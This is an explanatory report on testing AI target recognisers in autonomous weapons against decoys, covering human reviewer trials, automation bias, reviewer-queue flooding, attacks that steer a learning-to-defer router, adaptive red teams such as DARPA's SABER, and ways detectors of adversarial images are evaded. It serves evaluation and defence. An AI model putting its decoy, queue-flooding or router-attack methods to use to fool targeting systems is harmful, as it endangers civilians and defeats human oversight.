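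Escalation is also a danger. If both sides let machines respond to machines, an error on one side could set off a reply before anyone understood what had happened. Radar decoys could cause such an error cheaply, by accident or on purpose.

Critics also argue that the risk of deception is itself a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons. People under attack will look for ways to trick the weapons, and with no person watching, a successful trick may go unnoticed until the weapon has struck. An enemy might do worse than waste a drone, by making a bus resemble a military truck or steering the weapon towards its own side's troops. Software that recognises shapes cannot interpret the wider scene and call off the strike.

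People fall for decoys too. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers left bags of urine beside American sensors built to detect people by smell, and played recordings of vehicles next to microphones. American crews then bombed empty jungle. Nearly all the well-documented decoy successes in Ukraine also fooled people. Susceptibility to decoys alone therefore doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from the ones armies already use.

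Shared mistakes make the argument stronger. If one plywood decoy design fools a recogniser every time, 20 drones using that recogniser will all attack when they each encounter the decoy. Twenty operators who judged independently and were each fooled 20% of the time would attack about four times. Real operators share briefings and habits, so their errors overlap too, but they can warn each other by radio within minutes. Drones without communication links keep making the same mistake until someone updates them.

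How far this supports a ban depends on where the weapon searches. A shared mistake on an empty stretch of front wastes drones, but it could kill many people in a city like Zaporizhzhia, where a drone apparently guided by AI killed three people in July. The argument also depends on how recognisers perform now. If a future system rejected new decoy families more reliably than trained people did, susceptibility to deception would become a reason to remove the person, and supporters of a ban would have to rely on responsibility and human dignity instead.

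## Testing the people who receive the doubtful cases

The fallible reviewer's error rates, approving 20% of decoys and rejecting 10% of real howitzers, were assumed. An army can measure these rates for its own reviewers, but it also needs to know which pictures they get right. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the recogniser only adds delay, however accurate that reviewer is on average.

### What the person adds

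Suppose the recogniser passes on 100 doubtful pictures with its best guess for each, and 60 of the guesses are right. One group of reviewers sees only the pictures, while another also sees the guesses.

| Correct answers (all figures assumed) | Machine right (60 pictures) | Machine wrong (40 pictures) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reviewers who don't see its guess | 45 | 30 | 75 |
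| Reviewers who see its guess | 56 | 18 | 74 |

Reviewers who see the machine's guess correct only 45% of its mistakes, compared with 75% for those who don't, even though the two groups' totals are almost the same. The totals would differ more if the enemy improved its decoys and the machine got 80 of 100 pictures wrong. If reviewers corrected the same shares as before, those who don't see the guess would still get 75 right, while those who do would get only about 55.

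The tester should therefore report both the share of the system's mistakes that reviewers correct and the share of its right answers that they overturn. Both rates should include only pictures that the system would send to reviewers in real use. A plywood howitzer that the system scores at 0.95 may go straight to a strike, so a reviewer who spots it in a test should not raise the correction rate.

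### Setting up the trial

The 100-site recognition trial has produced 600 sightings. The tester applies the army's deferral rule to them and keeps the pictures the rule sends to human reviewers, both decoys and real guns. Reviewers would remember a picture they had already judged, so the tester splits the pictures into two similar sets. Half the reviewers judge set A without the machine's guess and set B with it, and the other half do the reverse. Reviewers therefore judge every picture under both conditions, but no reviewer sees the same picture twice.

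Reviewers should judge the unaided set first, because those who start with the recogniser's guesses might repeat its errors in the unaided set. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes people who kept making a biased AI's errors after the researchers took the AI away. The drawback of this order is that reviewers will have had more practice by the time they see the guesses. A third group that judges both sets unaided would show how much practice alone improves answers.

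Time and image quality also matter, since a reviewer with two minutes and a sharp still may do much better than one with ten seconds of compressed video. But each added condition leaves fewer judgements for each combination. Two kinds of screen, three time limits and two image qualities make 12 combinations. If 24 reviewers judge 60 pictures each and half show decoys, each combination gets 60 judgements of decoys. A measured approval rate of 20% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 32%, and the range is wider still because the same reviewers and decoy designs recur. A small army would do better to test only the conditions it expects in the field and one that gives reviewers more time or a clearer image.

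The screen should use the exact wording that reviewers will see in the field. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), a target-identification experiment, people distrusted a software agent most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported that it had "marked" the target. The agent's level of autonomy also differed between the two conditions, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

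### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors. The opposite, rejecting trustworthy advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that participants relied very strongly on worthless advice. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave advice that contradicted their answer at random half the time. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether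 to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, 135 participants recruited as students reversed 58% of their identifications, and 423 online participants reversed 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%. These drops apply only to trials where the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their answer when it agreed, so the students' accuracy over all trials probably fell about half as far, to around 63%.

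The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid on the screen disagreed with them, and 65% when a machine's disagreement appeared only in a text box. A plain label on a targeting screen could therefore have a similar effect.

The task made people dependent on advice because the symbol had disappeared and they could check the advice only against their memory, whereas a reviewer looking at a howitzer still has the picture. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military procedure. They suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. An army can include either arrangement in its trial as another kind of screen.

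In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C on their own, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C. These participants said they trusted the AI, and some wrote that it could not be wrong.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to target recognition. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. People changed their answers more often on harder pictures. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Someone who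 has taken a short course on AI may therefore rely on it more than someone who has taken none. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

### From students to trained crews

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education on the same task. In rounds where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

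The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure may be misleading. The cadets had five checkable rounds each, and an AI advised them in about 44% of all rounds, which comes to roughly 520 checkable rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a filter that should have removed them. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. An army can avoid this problem by recording the reviewer's first answer and counting only the pictures on which it differs from the machine's.

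The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly responded to this. If trained reviewers behave like the cadets, telling them how the recogniser performed on decoys could help. But the study can't show whether West Point's training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

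Experiments with students are useful for comparing screens. If seeing the machine's guess makes students miss far more decoys, an army has good reason to test its own crews for the same effect. But a student's error rate is a poor estimate of a crew's, because an artillery officer knows what the ground around a real gun looks like and crew members can ask one another. Crews are also tired, sometimes under fire, and responsible for the result.

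Experience with the machine could make crews worse at catching its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After a month of correct identifications, a crew may stop checking the recogniser just before a new family of decoys arrives. Twelve laboratory trials are too few to create that habit. A trial with crews could imitate that month by giving them several days of mostly correct guesses before the first decoys appear.

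Trained crews have also made both kinds of mistake in war. In 2003 a Patriot battery's crew acted on a wrong classification and shot down a British Tornado. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the ship's correct identification of it as civilian. Testing only whether reviewers resist bad advice could therefore lead an army to train them to ignore good advice.

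### When the queue overflows

Even excellent reviewers can't help with pictures they never open. If the assumed army has four reviewers who each need two minutes per case, together they can clear 120 cases an hour. On a normal day the system sends them 100 an hour. They can keep up with that, but if cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a case will wait about two minutes on average before anyone opens it.

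Then the enemy sets out plywood howitzers that add 300 cases an hour. The reviewers now receive 400 cases an hour and don't get to 280 of them. After one hour, a new picture at the back of the queue would wait 2 hours and 20 minutes.

The enemy may be able to do this with 30 decoys instead of 300. If ten drones an hour pass over the same 30 plywood guns and each drone sends a picture of every gun, the reviewers get 300 extra cases an hour from about $18,000 of plywood. Software that groups pictures by location would cut those 300 cases to 30 and show the reviewer each object from several angles. The army should try this software first, although it will fail if the drones report their positions inaccurately.

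If the extra cases are separate objects, the army has to choose among less attractive responses. Suppose 70 of the original 100 cases are howitzers, and the reviewers approve 20% of false objects and reject 10% of howitzers. The penalties are the same as those used to set the deferral thresholds, with 20 for a false engagement, 5 for a missed howitzer and 1 for each question. Suppose also that reviewers who hurry through all 400 pictures, with 36 seconds for each, approve 40% of false objects and reject 20% of howitzers. For triage, the thermal camera from the recognition trial first removes 80% of the false objects and 20% of the howitzers.

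| One hour (all figures assumed) | Howitzers struck | False objects struck | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, four reviewers | 63 | 6 | 255 |
| With decoys: review 120, hold on the rest | 19 | 20 | 772 |
| With decoys: review 120, strike the rest | 68 | 251 | 5,147 |
| With decoys: four reviewers hurry | 56 | 132 | 3,110 |
| With decoys: 14 reviewers | 63 | 66 | 1,755 |
| With decoys: triage, then four reviewers | 50 | 13 | 484 |
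| With decoys: hold on everything | 0 | 0 | 350 |

Ten more reviewers would clear the queue, but the army would then strike more decoys than howitzers. This is because only 17.5% of the cases are now real, and reviewers approve about one in five of the decoys they open. Adding reviewers would make sense if each made fewer mistakes.

If the recogniser gives plywood decoys and real targets similar scores, changing the threshold to cut the queue from 400 cases to 120 is no better than picking 120 at random. Triage works better because it uses evidence that the score leaves out, such as heat, at least until the enemy starts heating the decoys.

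Holding fire on everything has the lowest penalty of any response to the decoys, even though it leaves all 70 howitzers in action. But this depends on the assumptions. Triage would have a lower penalty than holding fire if reviewers approved only 5% of false objects (286), or if the penalty for striking plywood were 5 while other false engagements stayed at 20 (304). In either case, the worst response is to strike whatever nobody has reviewed. A tester should therefore check what the system does when a request for review times out, because a default chosen for days with few requests could cause most of the harm when there are many.

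The trial should include a surge. After an hour at the normal rate, the tester quadruples the rate at which pictures arrive, without warning, and records how many go unseen, how error rates change and whether anyone asks for help. Reviewers may hurry without noticing, and a test that gives them a fixed two minutes per picture would not show this.

### Learning whom to ask

Reviewers differ, so the system could also choose which of them to ask. In a method called learning to defer, developers train a second model, here called the router, to make that choice. For each case, the router scores the recogniser and each available expert, then assigns the case to whichever scores highest. It learns from records of who answered which cases correctly, and the reviewer trial produces such records. Training penalises the router when the recogniser or expert it chose answers wrongly, and can add a penalty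 for consulting an expert.

Suppose an artillery specialist approves 10% of decoys and rejects 10% of howitzers, while a less experienced reviewer approves 40% and rejects 5%. For an object with a 50% chance of being real, under the same penalties, the expected loss is 2.25 for asking the specialist, 2.5 for holding fire, and about 5.1 for asking the less experienced reviewer. Holding fire without asking anyone is therefore better than asking the less experienced reviewer. The fee for asking the specialist should rise as the specialist's queue grows, because with a fixed fee the router will keep sending cases to the specialist, who can clear only 30 an hour.

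Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that an attacker can exploit the router without tampering with the experts. They made small changes to pictures so that the router would choose the wrong expert. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, the system's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%. When the attack steered cases to the weakest of three experts, accuracy fell to 13.4%.

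The team then trained a router to keep its choices stable under such changes. Its accuracy was 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second, but only 67.0% on unaltered pictures. The defended system therefore does better overall only if the attacker alters more than about 15% of the pictures with the first attack, or 10% with the second. In an object-detection test, which is closer to what a targeting system does, the defence reduced performance on unaltered pictures much less. The undefended system's score fell from 44.4 to 9.7 under attack, while the defended one's fell from 43.9 to 39.0.

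The experts in these tests were simulations or other models, and the attacker changed pixels in finished images. Nobody tried to send a case to the wrong person by altering a physical object. The assumed army is more likely to face a cruder method. If the enemy learned that a weak reviewer handles the thermal images at night, it could heat its plywood decoys after dark.

One precaution is to assign a tenth of all cases to reviewers at random, which keeps each reviewer's error rates up to date and shows whether any one reviewer has started to receive an unusual share of decoys. Before deployment, the decoy builders can try to fool the router as well as the recogniser, and the tester can compare which reviewers received the cases before and after these attempts.

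### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the strike killed 123 schoolchildren. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe the strike was a US war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nobody has reported that a decoy was involved, but the case has become the main example of possible over-reliance on AI in targeting.

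The AI's role is disputed. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly cites outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on an AI system made by Palantir. Bloomberg reported that the system, Maven, had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. That person could still have relied too much on the AI, since automation bias affects people who have the final decision.

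The pace of the war may have contributed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that former officials suggest the people behind the AI systems may be unable to keep up. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would take two people working around the clock if each check took two minutes, but more than 80 if each took two hours. The published accounts don't give the length of each check, and planners may have checked many of the targets before the war.

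More time would not have helped reviewers who had only the same outdated file as the software. They needed a recent picture or someone who knew the town. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that after the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The verifying AI could catch an outdated entry if it draws on newer data, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it reads the same file. The assumed army can test whether its reviewers check newer evidence by including some targets for which a newer photograph contradicts the file, and counting how many reviewers open the photograph.

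## Scoring abstention against a deceiver who adapts

An army that has tested its recogniser and its reviewers still has to decide whether to use the system, or which of two systems to buy. Error rates alone aren't enough to decide this, because a system can lower its error rate by abstaining. One trial isn't enough either, because the enemy will change its decoys once it sees which ones fail.

### The risk-coverage curve

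A system has a different coverage and selective risk at every confidence threshold. To see them all, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list, calculating the error rate so far at each answer. Plotting that rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which normally rises because the doubtful answers come last.

The table gives points on the curve for an invented recogniser, System A, from trials with and without decoys.

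| Coverage (all figures assumed) | Selective risk without decoys | Selective risk with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 40% | 1% | 28% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 26% |
| At the threshold in use | 2% (coverage 80%) | 25% (coverage 75%) |

With decoys, System A's most confident answers are its least reliable. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore leave fewer answers, and a larger share of them would be wrong.

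Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. An error in the most confident answer raises the selective risk at every level of coverage. Among 100 answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.052 to the AURC, while an error in fiftieth place adds 0.007. In one of the paper's comparisons on a standard image collection, the method with higher accuracy and more informative confidences had the worse AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, on pictures that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

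Decoy testers most want to catch confident errors, but the extra weight on those errors comes from averaging over levels of coverage that no army would use, such as the most confident 1% of answers. One plywood gun with the wrong label in the answer key could therefore decide the whole comparison.

Traub and colleagues propose a replacement based on generalised risk, the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. The area under this curve (AUGRC) runs from 0 to 0.5, and an error in first place counts only about twice as much as one in fiftieth place. The switch changed the three best methods on five of their six datasets. If *a* is the accuracy and AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, then

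AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

Under this formula, high accuracy can make up for useless confidences. A recogniser with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8 has an AUGRC of 0.023. One with 96% accuracy and random confidences has an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUGRC is 0.020, which is better because lower scores are better. On ordinary pictures that ranking is defensible because the second recogniser makes fewer mistakes. But once decoys reduce its accuracy, its confidences will not help anyone find the errors.

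*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, points out that the AUGRC and the AUROC rank equally accurate systems identically. Reporting both for such systems therefore adds nothing. Either area can also mislead about the threshold in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a system that had a better area than its rival and was safer at coverages of 50 to 70%, but was worse at 80%. Areas are useful to developers who are comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, but an army should judge a system at the threshold it will use.

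Both areas also usually treat a strike on plywood and a strike on an occupied tractor as the same error. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two systems with equal accuracy can differ in value when some errors are more serious than others, and reports such differences among 20 language models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61%, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher when the seriousness of errors was counted, because it more often refused questions that had no proper answer. AI judges ranked the errors by seriousness.

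### Two ways to win against abstention

A deceiver can beat an abstaining system by making it confidently strike decoys or by making it abstain so often that it is useless. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that digital attacks changing only a system's confidence can do both at once, by making it accept its wrong answers and reject its right ones.

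A defence can also make a classifier more accurate under attack but make its confidence a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found this with several methods that train a classifier on altered images. A vendor using one of them could truthfully report the higher accuracy while more of the remaining errors passed the confidence threshold. The paper's own method did better on both measures, but only against tiny changes to pixels, so the result may not apply to plywood decoys.

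The score sheet therefore needs an error rate and an abstention rate, with separate counts of abstentions on plywood decoys and on real weapons. Abstaining on a decoy howitzer only takes up a reviewer's time, but if the system abstains on a real one, the army may also miss the chance to destroy it.

### Two systems compared

System B abstains more often than System A. As in the earlier calculations, a false engagement carries a loss of 20 and an abstention a loss of 1. We assume that the reviewer is always right and, for simplicity, that every error is a false engagement. The average loss per case is then 20 times the generalised risk, plus the share of cases on which the system abstains.

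| All figures assumed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Without decoys | 2% risk at 80% coverage | 4% risk at 70% coverage |
| Loss per case | 20 × 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.52 | 20 × 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.30 = 0.86 |
| With decoys | 25% risk at 75% coverage | 6% risk at 30% coverage |
| Loss per case | 20 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 4.00 | 20 × 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.06 |

A buyer who tested without decoys would choose System A, which makes half as many errors per answer and answers more often. If a share *q* of encounters include decoys, the loss per case is 0.52 + 3.48*q* for System A and 0.86 + 0.20*q* for System B. System B is therefore better when *q* is above about 0.10.

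A third option is to send every case to a person, at a loss of 1 each. When decoys are present, this is slightly better than System B, because an answer with a 6% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 1.2. Sending every case to a person becomes the best choice overall when decoys are present in more than 70% of encounters, provided that the reviewers can keep up.

The reviewers' accuracy also affects the comparison. If they wrongly approve a strike in one of every ten cases, the penalty for each abstention rises from 1 to 3, and System B is better only when decoys are present in at least about a fifth of encounters. If long queues raised the penalty above 7.5, System A would be better even if decoys were present in every encounter. An enemy that floods the reviewers with cases can therefore push an army towards the system that decoys fool more easily.

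System B's 6% may also be an average of very different results. Suppose the trial used five decoy families in equal numbers, and the risk was 1% with four of them and 26% with the fifth. An enemy who notices will build only the fifth. At the same coverage, System B's loss then rises to 20 × 0.26 × 0.30 + 0.70 = 2.26 per case, more than twice the loss from asking a person every time. The army should therefore base its decision on the worst family rather than the average.

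The family that scores worst may do so partly by chance. If a recogniser has a 10% chance of flagging any design each time it sees it, and the tester shows it 20 designs ten times each, there is a 77% chance that at least one design will be flagged three or more times. The tester should fly the worst few designs again and estimate their rates from the new flights only.

### A red team that learns

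In an adaptive test, the red team, which plays the enemy, needs a budget, feedback on which decoys worked, and several rounds to act on that feedback. The developers need time between rounds to retrain the recogniser, as they would in a war. In the last round, a second team builds decoys the developers have never seen, and the developers may no longer change the software.

| Round (all figures assumed) | What the red team knows | Recogniser | Designs that fool it | Real guns on which it abstains |
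|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is for | Original | 6 of 10 | 15% |
| 2 | Which designs worked in round 1 | Original | 9 of 10 | 15% |
| 3 | Which designs worked in round 2 | Retrained | 2 of 10 | 24% |
| 4 | Everything, from a copy of the retrained model | Retrained | 6 of 10 | 24% |
| Final | What the system is for (new team) | Retrained again, then fixed | 7 of 20 | 31% |

If the test stopped after round 3, the vendor could report that retraining had cut the number of successful designs from nine to two. In round 4 the same model does much worse, which suggests that the red team in round 3 had not worked out what had changed. Retraining also makes the system abstain on more real guns, with the share doubling between the first round and the last.

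Counting successes doesn't measure the red team's effort. At $600 for each plywood gun, ten designs cost $6,000, or about $670 per successful design in round 2, $3,000 in round 3 and $1,000 in round 4. Including labour and design time would raise all three figures, so the red team should log its hours.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, reports both how often attackers succeeded and how many attempts they made. Paid attackers refined their attempts against three versions of a system. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task. Against a hardened model they succeeded on 12%, with 52 attempts, and when a monitor also checked the hardened model's output they succeeded on 7%, with 43 attempts. The attackers thus made more attempts against the hardened model than against the original but succeeded less often. They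 made fewer attempts with the monitor than against the hardened model alone, so part of the drop from 12% to 7% may be because they gave up sooner.

The test will overstate how well developers keep up with new decoys if they get six months to retrain between rounds but the enemy could redesign a decoy in a week. Retraining on new decoys can also make a recogniser worse at handling old ones, so each round should include a few designs from earlier rounds.

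The final round matters because success against a familiar red team may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that, for language-model agents, training on a more successful automated red team's attacks did not necessarily produce a system that better resisted unseen attacks. Decoy builders who work together for months will probably develop shared habits, and a recogniser can learn to spot those habits instead of learning to tell plywood from steel.

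### DARPA's plan for a military red team

SABER, DARPA's programme to attack battlefield AI systems, is the closest official plan to such a test. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two nine-month exercises, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and one against a drone. The red team runs experiments after one, three, six and nine months and is supposed to improve each time. It may combine physical objects, such as patches, with hacking and electronic warfare.

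The programme scores the red team with

*R* = 1/(θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A higher *R* means a more effective red team, and the goal for the fourth experiment is an *R* 40% above the first. (For the drone, the slides enter the mission failure rate as the performance under attack, which would lower the score as attacks improved. Bastian presumably means the success rate.)

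Including time and cost is sensible, but adding everything together can hide how much damage an attack does, which is what a buyer most needs to know. With equal weights, an attack that leaves the system with 90% of its performance, at a time and cost of 0.1 each, gets an *R* of 2.7. An attack that leaves it with only 10%, at a time and cost of 0.6 each, gets 2.3. An army deciding whether to accept a weapon should look at the damage separately from the time and cost, because an enemy at war may be willing to spend more of both on the second attack.

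DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will work at four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and will learn between experiments. Each event will last at least seven days. Making the tested systems more robust is outside the programme's scope, although their developers will get feedback. SABER may therefore measure how quickly attackers improve but not how quickly developers recover, and an acceptance test needs to measure both.

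Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for SABER. If the planned 24 months began with that contract, they will end in early 2028, and results may not come before then.

### A contest that allowed abstention

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google and OpenAI proposed a public version of this kind of test. A model had to label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers had the model's full code and could submit any picture they liked. The model could abstain on every attack without penalty, but a single confident error meant defeat. To prevent models from abstaining on everything, the rules required perfect answers on at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures.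 The first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money.

Several of these rules would suit an army. The organisers planned to publish successful attacks every week, and each new model had to withstand all earlier attacks before it could enter. Setting a minimum coverage on ordinary pictures also stops a model from doing well by abstaining on everything. But letting models abstain on attacks without penalty suits a contest better than a battlefield, where every doubtful decoy takes up a reviewer's time.

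Under the contest's rules, a recogniser that mistook a good plywood howitzer for a real one would not have made an error. A picture counted only if every human judge agreed on what it showed, and judges who saw the decoy from the air would agree that it was a howitzer. An army's answer key therefore has to come from the crew that placed the object.

The contest began with a warm-up against three fixed kinds of attack. Google's standard models did badly, and one of them got only 1.6% of the pictures right in one attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three attacks at 80% coverage. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still describes the organisers as checking that entry and preparing the full contest. The perfect score therefore covers only attacks that the developers knew in advance. The full contest,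 in which people would invent new attacks, appears never to have been run.

### What theory can guarantee

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that abstention can protect a classifier against arbitrary test inputs, including ones that an attacker chose with full knowledge of the classifier. Their method first trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then searches for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees on many inputs in the whole unlabelled test batch. If there is one, the training data isn't enough to tell which is right, so the system abstains wherever they disagree. The search continues until no such rival remains.

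With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the share of test inputs that the system gets wrong and the share of genuine, unaltered inputs that it rejects are each, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/δ).

Here *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. With *d* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights has a far larger *d*, so the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

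The approach does catch repetition, which methods based on single pictures miss. In an experiment with handwritten letters, an attacker found examples that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. Each copy looked ordinary, but the cluster was suspicious, and the method rejected most of it. Fifty plywood howitzers built from the same drawings might form such a cluster. A drone that must judge one object at a time couldn't use this check, but analysts could run it after each flight.

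The proof has two larger gaps. It limits how many inputs the system rejects from the same source as the training data, but not how many it rejects of a new kind. The system may therefore reject every real howitzer under an unfamiliar net, and the deceiver can still win by making it abstain endlessly. The main version of the proof also assumes that the right label depends only on the input. If a steel howitzer and a plywood one produce the same picture at 2 kilometres, no rule that uses only the picture can label both correctly.

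*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a newer guarantee that shows this second problem. If the system rejects at most a share η of inputs like the training data, its error on the test inputs it accepts is at most about (λ + training error)/η, where λ usually stands for the smallest combined error that any available rule makes on the training and test data. If λ and the training error add up to 0.1%, a system that may reject 5% of such inputs has an error of at most about 2%. If plywood and steel look identical, λ is large and the bound is too high to be useful.

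*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, with no assumptions about the data, a fast method for rejecting whole test sets would also yield a fast method for rejecting single inputs. For an army, declaring a whole flight suspicious may therefore be no easier than judging each object. It also follows that rejecting whole test sets is hard even for some very simple kinds of rule. For one of those kinds, the difficulty disappears if the system can obtain the correct labels for inputs it chooses. The nearest equivalent for an army would be sending someone to inspect the objects whose identity would settle the most doubt.

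### Objects that arrive one at a time

In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to that of a searching drone. Inputs arrive one after another, and an attacker can insert any number of false ones among the ordinary ones. The system is penalized for every mistake and for abstaining on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one.

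The results depend heavily on whether the system is given the distribution of ordinary inputs. For 10,000 inputs and the simplest kind of rule (*d* = 1), a system given the distribution makes at most 32 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. Without it, the system has to trade one kind of error against the other. Ignoring constant factors, it can have about 100 mistakes and 100 needless abstentions, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions. The method in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), published nine months earlier, allowed roughly 1,000 of each. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, for the hardest problems of a given *d*, no method can improve on the new trade-off by more than a constant factor.

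For an army, this is a good argument for surveying what normally stands in a sector before the enemy fills it with decoys. The numbers will not transfer, however. The trade-off for an unknown distribution holds in full only against an attacker who fixes the false inputs in advance. Against one who adapts, the guarantee covers fewer kinds of rule and includes much larger factors. For a linear rule with ten inputs, one of these factors is 10⁵, which is more than the 10,000 cases in the example. The guarantee also assumes that the system learns the right answer at least every time it makes a prediction, but when a drone destroys itself on a target, often nobody knows what it hit.

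The other obstacle is that the paper assumes abstaining has no penalty. Its example is a processor that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If the processor declines to guess on a malicious input, it only runs at normal speed, but when an army's targeting system abstains, it adds a case to the reviewers' queue.

### Detectors that claim too much

A vendor may offer a separate detector that rejects manipulated pictures before the recogniser labels them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and showed how to evade all of them.

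Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains part of the reason. Suppose a system either rejects or correctly labels every version of a picture changed by no more than ε. Anyone could turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. When the system rejects a picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because it covers the unaltered original, which the system accepts, and the label is correct because every picture searched is within ε of that original.

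The search would take far too long in practice, but its existence lets buyers check a vendor's claim. If a detector can reject or correctly label 90% of inputs despite changes of a certain size, then a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes half that size must also be possible. In one example, the best classifiers at the time reached only about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Researchers later broke many of these detectors completely.

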